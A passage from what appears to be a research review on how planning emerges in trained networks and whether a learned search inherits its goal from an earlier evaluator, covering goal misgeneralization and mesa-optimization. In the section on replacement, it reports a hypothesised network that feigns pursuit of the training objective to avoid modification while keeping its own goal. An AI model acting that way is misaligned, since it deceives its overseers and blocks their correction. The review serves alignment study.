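The researchers wrote the rollout routine, but the agent had to learn when to use it and what to do with the result. After training, about 30% of its steps were rollouts. The agent became more likely to make the first imagined move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. Performance fell when the researchers banned rollouts, and when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

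Jensen's agent learned to use a simulator that was only as good as the agent's own knowledge, whereas most of the language models tested by Qian and colleagues gained nothing from a perfect one. Training may explain the difference, since the agent practised on eight million episodes in which using rollouts well earned more reward. Training also taught the world model to predict the next position and the goal, and the policy to choose real moves, but it did not adjust either of them to make the rollouts more informative.

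Each rollout adjusted the agent's policy slightly, and the next rollout used the improved policy, so the agent also didn't need a separate step to compare complete plans. This loop is simpler than storing and ranking several candidate plans, so it may be easier for evolution or training to produce.

The agent's behaviour resembled that of people and rats in some ways. In the same mazes, 94 people tended to think for longer where the agent was more likely to use a rollout, although the correlation was only 0.19, and 0.07 after allowing for distance to the goal. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze with movable walls. The rats were more likely to make the first move of a replay if the replay reached the goal without crossing a wall. When a rat replayed several paths in a row, the later ones reached the goal more often. As with Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences, these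 findings are correlations, and the rats may already have known where they were going.

Agents of every size used fewer rollouts as training continued, and smaller networks often used more than larger ones. This fits the idea that a good policy gradually replaces search. Jensen and colleagues suggest that animals keep planning because they rarely get enough experience to learn a good immediate response to every situation. People did well in the maze right after reading the instructions, while the agent needed millions of episodes.

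*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a different division of work, in which place cells recall the goal from sights and other cues, and planning uses grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. Grid cells also help an animal keep track of its movements, so in this model, too, planning relies on cells that are useful for something else.

### From evolution to training

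Brains make it plausible that planning can develop from parts that first had other uses, but the history is uncertain. Neural circuits leave few fossils, so researchers have to infer the order in which abilities evolved from living species. Even in those species, it can be hard to tell whether an animal is planning. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* notes that a bird planning from memory would have to store suitable summaries of its past, retrieve the relevant ones and use them to decide what to do. The paper leaves open whether the birds do this.

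Evolution can also change the brain's layout, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts connections within a layout that engineers have fixed. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, so it encodes rules for growing a brain and for learning. A mutation in one of these rules can create a new pathway between two regions.

Animals also learn during their lives, so evolution may not have had to build a complete planner. It could have supplied a map, a value signal and a way to pause. Each animal could then have discovered when to use them together, as Jensen's agent did. Keller and colleagues consider it an open question how experience refines a world model beyond its genetic starting point.

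The biggest difference may be what gets rewarded. An animal has to find its way home, remember where food was, avoid danger and choose between actions, and natural selection can improve a part that helps with any of these. A network trained on a single game is rewarded only for what improves its play. Training on varied text is closer to the animal's situation because it also rewards many separate abilities.

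## Planning in which the parts cannot be separated

A learned planner need not have three distinct parts that are each either present or missing, although the joint-requirement claim assumes that it does and engineers often build planners that way. If one mechanism can do some of the work of two parts, badly at first and better later, there may be no stage of training at which all the parts have to appear together.

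### Storing where the agent tends to go

The successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, lies between a world model and a value function. For every pair of states it stores a number M(s, s′), the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. Let T hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy, and let r hold the reward for being in each state. Then

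M = (I − γT)⁻¹ and V = Mr,

where I is the identity matrix. M equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, so it adds up the predictions for every number of steps ahead.

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and the run then ends. With γ = 0.5, the first row of M is [1, 0.5, 0.25], because the agent visits state 1 now, state 2 one step later and state 3 two steps later. If state 3 gives a reward of 1, V(1) is 0.25. If the reward moves to state 2, the agent can adapt to the new goal without simulating any steps. It updates r and multiplies it by M once, which gives a V(1) of 0.5.

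An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning, without inverting a matrix. After each move, it shifts the row for the state it left towards one visit to that state plus γ times the row for the state it reached. With a learning rate of 0.5 and every entry starting at 0, two walks along the chain give a first row of [0.75, 0.125, 0]. These numbers are far from correct, but they already give state 1 a positive value when the reward is at state 2. M is also useful without planning. Dayan meant it to help value estimates generalise, on the principle that states with similar futures should have similar representations.

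A stored long-range prediction also avoids the build-up of errors that comes from predicting one step at a time, as AIhub's *the successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) points out. The price, according to *Predictive representations* (2024), is flexibility, because stored answers are accurate only for certain questions. A changed reward is one of those questions, but a changed route is not:

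| Situation | V(1) from the stored M | True V(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at state 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward moves to state 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward at state 3, but the way from 2 to 3 has closed | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent with a separate world model could change one entry of T and recalculate every value. An agent with only M has to go through the chain again, and its row for state 1 reflects the change only after its row for state 2 does.

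M also reflects the agent's habits. Suppose the right corridor of the maze contains a fork where the agent always turns left. If a reward appears down the other branch, entering the corridor gets no credit under M, because M predicts the usual left turn. A search would also consider the other branch.

### Models that predict only what matters for value

In the successor representation, the world model merges with the policy. It can also merge with the evaluator. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should not try to predict everything. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, a planner repeatedly calculates the average of

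r + γv(s′)

over the actions that π takes and the states s′ that follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they always produce the same result.

Suppose going left is equally likely to take the maze agent to a mossy square or a dry one, and both are worth 0.9. A model that always predicts moss is wrong half the time, but it still gives the correct result of 0.81, so it is as good for planning as an accurate model. If the dry square's value drops to 0.5, the correct result is 0.63, but the model still gives 0.81. Whether the model is good enough therefore depends on the values the evaluator assigns to the squares.

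Adding policies and functions rules out more models, until only the true one remains. Grimm and colleagues calculated that with 20 states and five actions, a model of the transitions has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. If the model has to be correct for five sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different functions, at most 1,000 can still vary, and with 20 such functions, none can. They also proved that a model fitted to predict transitions as well as possible can miss a value-equivalent solution that it could have represented, because it may use its limited capacity on details that do not affect value.

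MuZero puts this idea into practice. One learned function encodes the current observation as an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action, and outputs the next internal state and a reward. A third outputs a policy and a value for any internal state. Training takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the recorded actions through the model and compares three outputs with their targets at every step:

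| Output | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent actually received |
| Policy | How often the tree search tried each action |
| Value | The real rewards over the next few steps, plus the search's estimate of what follows |

This training never compares the internal state with the next screen or board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, objects to the usual "tripartite separation" of representation, model and planning because the separation prevents an agent from adjusting its model to suit its planning.

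*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as a way to learn a value-equivalent model. He et al. tested how well MuZero learns such a model. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks and compared the models' predicted rewards with the real ones. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew over longer stretches, even when the models predicted rewards for the policy that had collected the training data.

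He and colleagues saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In two of the three tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. If a model does not assign a higher value to a better policy, searching deeper in that model will not find that policy.

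He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, much like extra layers in a network. This would be consistent with MuZero's strong play, which only requires the model to work with MuZero's own policy and value function. But such a model is poorly suited to reuse, because a planner with a different policy or goal could not rely on it.

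### Where a Sokoban network keeps its plan

Programmers wrote MuZero's tree search, but the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied had to learn its whole planning procedure from reward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this type plans. The network sees a picture of the puzzle and runs the same three layers three times before each move. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square.

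In 59 of these, the path channels, high numbers trace the future path of a box or of the agent. About half of them stand for a single direction. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. The other jobs of a planner are all done with the same numbers:

| Job | How the network does it |
|---|---|
| Holding the plan | High numbers in the path channels |
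| Predicting moves | Weights that extend a path by one square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets |
| Scoring | The size of the same numbers, with negative ones at walls |
| Selecting | Weights through which the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others |

When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number, and the weights that normally extend the path carry this number back along it. The path then fades, and a weaker alternative can replace it. When the researchers forced the numbers near one wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other within two steps, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the two directions.

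The path channels carry most of the long-term plan. Erasing what they held from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Four networks trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of mechanism.

Removing the evaluator from this network would damage the world model, because the weights that predict where a box will go also spread the positive and negative signals that rank the paths. In a talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers claim only to have found "sort of a value function". Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the numbers that represent a path do not fall as the path gets longer. The network prefers short routes because they grow from target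 to box sooner and suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is debatable because the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

A fused mechanism can, in principle, improve gradually. Suppose the network extends a path correctly by one square with probability k, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a complete path and 0 otherwise. If every level needs three extensions, the expected reward is k³, and training that follows the gradient of this reward takes 33 units of time to raise k from 0.01 to 1. If a third of the levels need one extension, a third need two and a third need three, the expected reward is (k + k² + k³)/3, and the same improvement takes about 1.3 units. Fusing the parts therefore isn't enough to remove the delay, which disappears only when there are easy levels that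 reward a planner for looking one square ahead.

Sokoban has easy cases of this kind, because the agent earns a reward for each box it puts on a target, and a box close to its target needs only a short path. Path length also seems to be a matter of degree in the network, which was trained only on 10 by 10 boards but solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. They did not track how the mechanism formed, so it remains a guess that short paths came first.

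### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

The Sokoban network's design is unusually convenient for planning because its hidden state contains a map of the puzzle and its layers run repeatedly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of planning in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without Leela's tree search. This network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

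They ran the network on a puzzle, replaced its activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less it favoured the correct move. The square where the player's following move would land, two turns ahead, mattered far more than most. Replacing its activity in a middle layer would, on average, cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role had less than a third of this effect in log-odds. A simple probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

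Part of Leela's world model seems to lie in its attention heads. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of its 360 heads link squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. They blocked the information leaving the later move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would make that move. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

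The researchers think these heads probably also do many simpler jobs. A head that links a knight to the squares it attacks would help the network notice threats on the current board. The same head helps predict what a later knight move would achieve when it is applied to the square where the knight will land. Here the network can go from judging the present to predicting the future without a new world model, as long as information about the future move is in a place where an existing head can use it.

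Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several, which search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves. Different attention heads were involved depending on the position, for example on whether the opponent would capture the piece that had just moved and whether checkmate was near. The network may therefore have several partial look-ahead mechanisms instead of one general procedure.

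Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela does not always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but was not the final choice. The look-ahead mechanisms were working normally. Late layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, and steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose, so using that output to compare the two would have corrected nearly all these mistakes. A network can thus contain look-ahead and a good evaluator while its final choice depends on something else.

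### Decoding the future and planning for it

Evidence that a network represents the future is even easier to misread in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, although the model plans nothing. To count as planning, they require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

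One of their tests was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". They tried Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. The researchers found features inside the models that represented the coming noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, including in the models with four and eight billion parameters, which often got the article wrong. Those two models had far fewer of the features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The mechanism can therefore be useful some of the time even when it is only partly developed.

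This planning did not extend to harder tasks. When the models wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, changing the internal signal for the rhyme often changed the final word in the larger models, but did not reliably change the rest of the line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with common ones that reduce the training loss most. They suggest that ordinary text training may also weaken the pressure to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, whereas a model that learns from its own output has to continue from the "a" it wrote.

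Other work from 2026 finds a similar gap. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information suitable for planning appeared at the line break as models grew, in all three families tested. But most of the models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, still relied on the last word before the break. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat chance for at least four events ahead. Beyond the next event, however, they did not beat predictors that saw only the text so far, so their longer-range success may reflect what any careful reader could guess. Steering with a probe's direction changed the mix of events in OLMo but not in Gemma, where the probes had been the most accurate.

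### What separate parts are still needed for

Separate parts make a planner easier to reuse. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that an agent whose model of the world is independent of its task can take on a new task by changing the goal, without relearning how the world works. *Searching for Search* suggests that gradient descent might favour modules because most changes break something when everything depends on everything else. Defenders of learned search propose reusing one search on smaller subproblems, which would also require a target that can change.

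The trained networks described here give this argument little support so far. Their mechanisms are mostly fused or specific to one kind of case, as one would expect if training takes whatever improvement is nearest. Fusion also makes planning harder to detect. *Searching for Search* warns that the more a network compresses its representations, the more they resemble noise. Probes can also mislead, as earlier probes of the Sokoban network did by relying partly on channels that only correlated with the plan. Using those probes to redirect the agent's own movements worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for changing the path channels directly. A researcher who looked for a separate world model, evaluator and selection loop might wrongly conclude that a fused network did not plan.

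Fusing the parts greatly weakens the irreducibility argument for planning within a familiar task. Its second premise is that each part is useless alone, but the Sokoban network has no separate parts, and a weaker version of the whole network could still solve easier levels. General-purpose search, however, has to work for combinations of goals and situations that did not occur in training. It therefore needs predictions that remain correct when the policy changes, and a way to evaluate those predictions against any goal. The successor representation can adapt to new rewards but not to new routes, MuZero's model is unreliable away from its own policy, and Qwen's planning for "an" did not help it plan a rhyme.

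The argument therefore moves to the step from fused planners to general ones, where it is weaker than before. Grimm and colleagues' result suggests how a model could make that step gradually. Each sufficiently different policy or value function added in training rules out some models that only work in special cases, until the remaining model is correct for any goal. A varied enough training environment could thus separate the world model from the evaluator. But the result assumes that the network is large enough to represent the true model. A smaller network might learn a collection of special cases instead. The result also covers only the model, and there is no comparable result for a selection procedure that works with any goal.

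## Whether an existing evaluator sets the goal of later search

Even a search procedure that works for any goal needs a particular goal each time it runs, because it has to score the outcomes it predicts in order to rank them. The inheritance argument is that a newly learned search would get this goal from an evaluator the network already has. Evaluators are useful for other purposes before search develops, so the network probably has one by the time it begins to search. Connecting the search to that evaluator takes a smaller change than building a new one, so training should produce a search that uses the existing evaluator. The mesa-objective would then start out as whatever that evaluator scores highly, including outcomes it scores highly by mistake.

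Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the order in which an agent's parts develop during training. Each update improves one part given the parts that already exist, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. An agent pursuing a proxy, something that merely correlated with reward in training, only has to model how its actions affect the proxy. An agent pursuing the training objective itself may also have to model how the proxy affects the objective, and this second model is of little use until the first one works.

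Proxies also save computation. If a child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

### How search extends the reach of a proxy

The maze agent from the earlier example has an evaluator that learned to score redness because every exit door in training was red. Without search, the agent moves towards any red thing within two steps. In new mazes with blue doors and a red barrier placed at random between 1 and 20 steps from the start, the barrier is within range at the start in 10% of mazes. If the agent keeps the same evaluator but searches ten steps ahead, this rises to 50%.

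In the training mazes, the same change just helps the agent find more exits, so training reinforces it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes this risk for agents that plan with a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate model of the environment can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

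### What a value function amounts to as a goal

A value function only predicts reward under the agent's current policy, whereas the inheritance argument treats the evaluator as a goal. Suppose a search can reach two rooms. Under its current policy, the agent earns 0.6 from room A but only 0.5 from room B, where it always takes a wrong turn. A search that began in B would earn 0.9, but a search that scores the rooms by the old value function picks A. If the agent sometimes visits B and searches from there, its estimate for B will rise towards 0.9 and it will come to prefer B. An inherited value function therefore gives search a goal that changes as training continues.

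A more lasting problem arises when the value function is correct in training and wrong elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so having a key almost guaranteed a reward. Suppose a value function values each key at 0.9 and each opened chest earns 1. In a maze with more keys than chests, a one-step search with these values would collect every key before opening a chest, because picking up a key gains 0.9, while opening a chest uses up a key and so gains only 0.1.

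The agents did much the same. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which they had already collected. This fits the calculation, but Langosco and colleagues did not show that the agents performed it, and simple reflexes could produce the same behaviour.

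### When search corrects the evaluator

Search can also take an agent to places where its evaluator is wrong. Suppose a few training mazes contain a red barrier eight steps from the start. An agent that reacts only to nearby red things rarely reaches it. An agent that searches walks straight to the barrier, receives no reward, and lowers the value it assigns to redness.

This correction needs real rewards, an evaluator that learns from what the search does, and training mazes where some red things are not doors. In earlier examples where one of these was missing, MR.Q's search kept the agent from testing its overestimated values, and a language model trained against a frozen critic lost its early gains.

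The number of exceptions needed seems to vary. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, they instead let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because "go to the top right" remained a good guide.

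*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze and found that the agent still learned the proxy goal when few training mazes exposed it. Training more often on mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result made the proxy goal less common but did not always remove it. Searching for the evaluator's mistakes might have a similar effect, but only if the training mazes contain situations that reveal them.

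Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers could write the search by hand and train the evaluator directly to predict reward. Training would then correct a wrong prediction even if it happened to lead to a good action. If training could select an objective only through behaviour, it would not correct a wrong objective in that case. By this reasoning, a search that inherits a well-trained critic might have a better goal than one that develops its own, though the critic could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

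### More than one possible source

A network may have several evaluators that disagree. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, where they had trained an actor and a critic together. The critic gave its highest values to places beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then let the agent pass through the wall. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. But each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

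If this agent began to search using its critic's scores, it might stop at the wall. Its apparent goal would change from "move right" to "reach the wall", even though neither the critic nor the training objective had changed. Search only extends the reach of the evaluator it uses, but adding search can change which evaluator controls behaviour. Earlier examples also suggest that an evaluator can exist without fully controlling behaviour. Value signals in a rat's orbitofrontal cortex seem to guide learning more than choice, and Leela's policy sometimes rejects moves that its own value output favours.

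A general-purpose search could avoid a fixed evaluator by taking its goal as an input, as a route planner takes a destination. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes making an AI safe by finding such a search inside it and changing its target. If networks develop this kind of search, an old evaluator will not determine what the search can pursue. But another part of the network must supply the target, and that part may have inherited the old evaluator's preferences.

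Critics also doubt that a search's goal could be changed cleanly. A chess engine relies on heuristics that estimate who is likely to win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help. The shortcuts that make a search fast may therefore tie it to its original goal.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, a proposal about how human values form, resembles the inheritance argument but posits many motives instead of one evaluator. Its proponents define a value as a "contextual influence on decision-making" and a shard as a group of such influences produced by similar rewards.

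Suppose a baby's brain has an innate reward for sugar. The baby first learns to reach for a juice pouch when it sees one. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn round, sees a pouch and drinks. The reward makes it more likely to turn round whenever it believes juice is behind it. Simple planning develops in the same way, because the baby gets rewarded for taking steps that it predicts will bring juice into view. Planning then serves motives that the baby already had, and each motive reinforces the plans that lead to its object.

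On this view, the baby plans to get juice rather than the sugar reward itself, because thoughts about juice led to the reward. Planning can also change the balance between motives. For example, someone might plan to avoid the sweets aisle to keep a craving from becoming active. Motives that can influence plans may therefore gain power over those that only react, so a search might not inherit all the old motives equally.

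The proponents acknowledge that the details of the baby's development are speculative. Critics object that the theory must be made more mathematically precise before it can yield specific predictions, and that much of what is right in it had already appeared elsewhere. Others point to evidence that personality traits are partly heritable. The proponents reply that genes could affect how the brain learns without encoding particular values.

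### The case for replacement

The opposing view is that further training replaces early proxies. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned searcher to "first become competent at optimizing proxies, then possibly start becoming more robustly aligned". A stronger version of the view holds that a proxy's origin matters little, because training keeps the motives that produce rewarded behaviour and should remove any proxy that lowers reward.

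We can infer little from this reasoning about proxies that training doesn't penalize. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post that develops this approach, notes that almost identical behaviour in training can come from different motives, which can lead to radically different outcomes later. It also concedes that the approach omits how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

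Hubinger and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the network learns what the training objective is but keeps its own goal. If that goal extends beyond the next update, the network might pursue the training objective to avoid being modified. Its own goal would then hardly affect its behaviour, so training would do little to change that goal. The network would have to be able to model its own training and expect the threat of modification to end.

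### How much of an early goal survives

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested directly whether later training replaces an early goal. They trained 12 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them on different goals, for 108 agents in all. They measured each agent's preferences by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

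Values from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew stronger, and the agents learned to value the other feature of the new goal much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1, each stage of training makes the change

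w ← w + φ(1 − φ·w)/‖φ‖².

Here w lists the values of the features, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature. The change spreads any shortfall equally over the goal's own features and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an agent trains to reach a red cross and then a red ring:

| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring as well | If trained only on the red ring |
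|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After both stages, the red ring is worth 1 and the red cross 1.25, so an agent offered both would favour the cross, its old goal. Training never corrects this because the second stage contains no crosses.

The researchers' full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, predicted the agents' preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so coming first gave a goal only a small advantage. The experiment is evidence that early values persist, but Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed and did not test whether any of them searched. The same kind of policy may have produced the behaviour in both stages.

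The proxy that an agent learns can also be arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, and some agents seem to have learned to find it mainly through one, others mainly through the other. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the gem and many preferred the line, although their training differed only in the random seed. If a later search used evaluators learned this way, two agents with identical training scores could pursue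 different goals.

An agent may also lack a concept that a better goal requires. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied CoinRun again and found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. A search added to that agent would be unable to pursue coins until further training taught the network to recognise them.

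These experiments show that training can produce flawed evaluators and preferences that a later search might inherit, but none of them shows a search inheriting a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Changing a goal inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of the cheese-maze networks. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances correctly predicted which it would choose in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when this distance was shorter,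 even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path.

Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

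Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a large positive value could also redirect the agent. It often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. On small mazes, the agent's average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square was 0.647. Changing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695, and placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in other ways. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

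The network therefore has a goal signal that researchers can change without retraining, which is what a retargetable search would need. But nobody has shown that this network searches, and the cheese signal competes with a preference for the corner. If the network did develop search, its goal could come from the cheese signal, the corner preference or some mixture of them, and we can't predict which from the inheritance argument.

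### Preferences that reward models inherit

A reward model is an evaluator that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually make one by retraining an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models keep preferences from the original language models.

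The researchers recorded how ten reward models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to score words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". Gemma and Llama themselves showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before developers had trained them to follow instructions.

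To rule out differences in the later training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stabilised about a third of the way through training. Reducing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With that much data, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

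These results partly support both sides, because later training weakened the inherited preferences but often left some in place. They cover only one-word answers and a few families of models. They also show that an evaluator can inherit preferences from a text predictor, but not that a search inherits its goal from an evaluator. If engineers used such a reward model to choose among candidate answers, its preferences would become the goal of that search, but only because the engineers had connected the two.

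Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a broader kind of inheritance in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The assistant's motives would then come partly from characters the model had learned before developers trained it to be an assistant.

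### An experiment that would decide the question

A direct test would give agents different evaluators before they can search, then train them all to search in the same mazes. In the first stage, one group would see only red, unlit doors, and another would see only grey doors with a lamp above them. These first mazes would be simple enough to solve without planning, and the researchers would check that each evaluator had learned the intended proxy. A third group would skip this stage.

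All three groups would then train in harder mazes that reward planning, where every door is both red and lit. Finally, they would have to choose between a distant red object and a distant lamp, neither at a door.

| Group | Doors in the first stage | Choice if search inherits the old evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red, unlit | The red object |
| B | Grey, lit | The lamp |
| C | No first stage | Whichever feature is easier to learn |

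If groups A and B both made the same choice as group C, the early evaluator would not have set the goal. If A and B chose as the table predicts, the researchers would still have to show that search caused those choices, because old reflexes could produce them too. The researchers could first look for planning inside the networks, as others have done with Sokoban. They could then raise the early evaluator's score for one predicted square while leaving the agent's view of the maze unchanged. If the agent changed its plan to pass through that square, its search would be using the early evaluator.

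Repeating the second stage with a few red objects and lamps that are not at doors would show how many counterexamples are needed to replace an inherited goal. Comparing agents that can search with agents that cannot would show whether search speeds up or slows that replacement.
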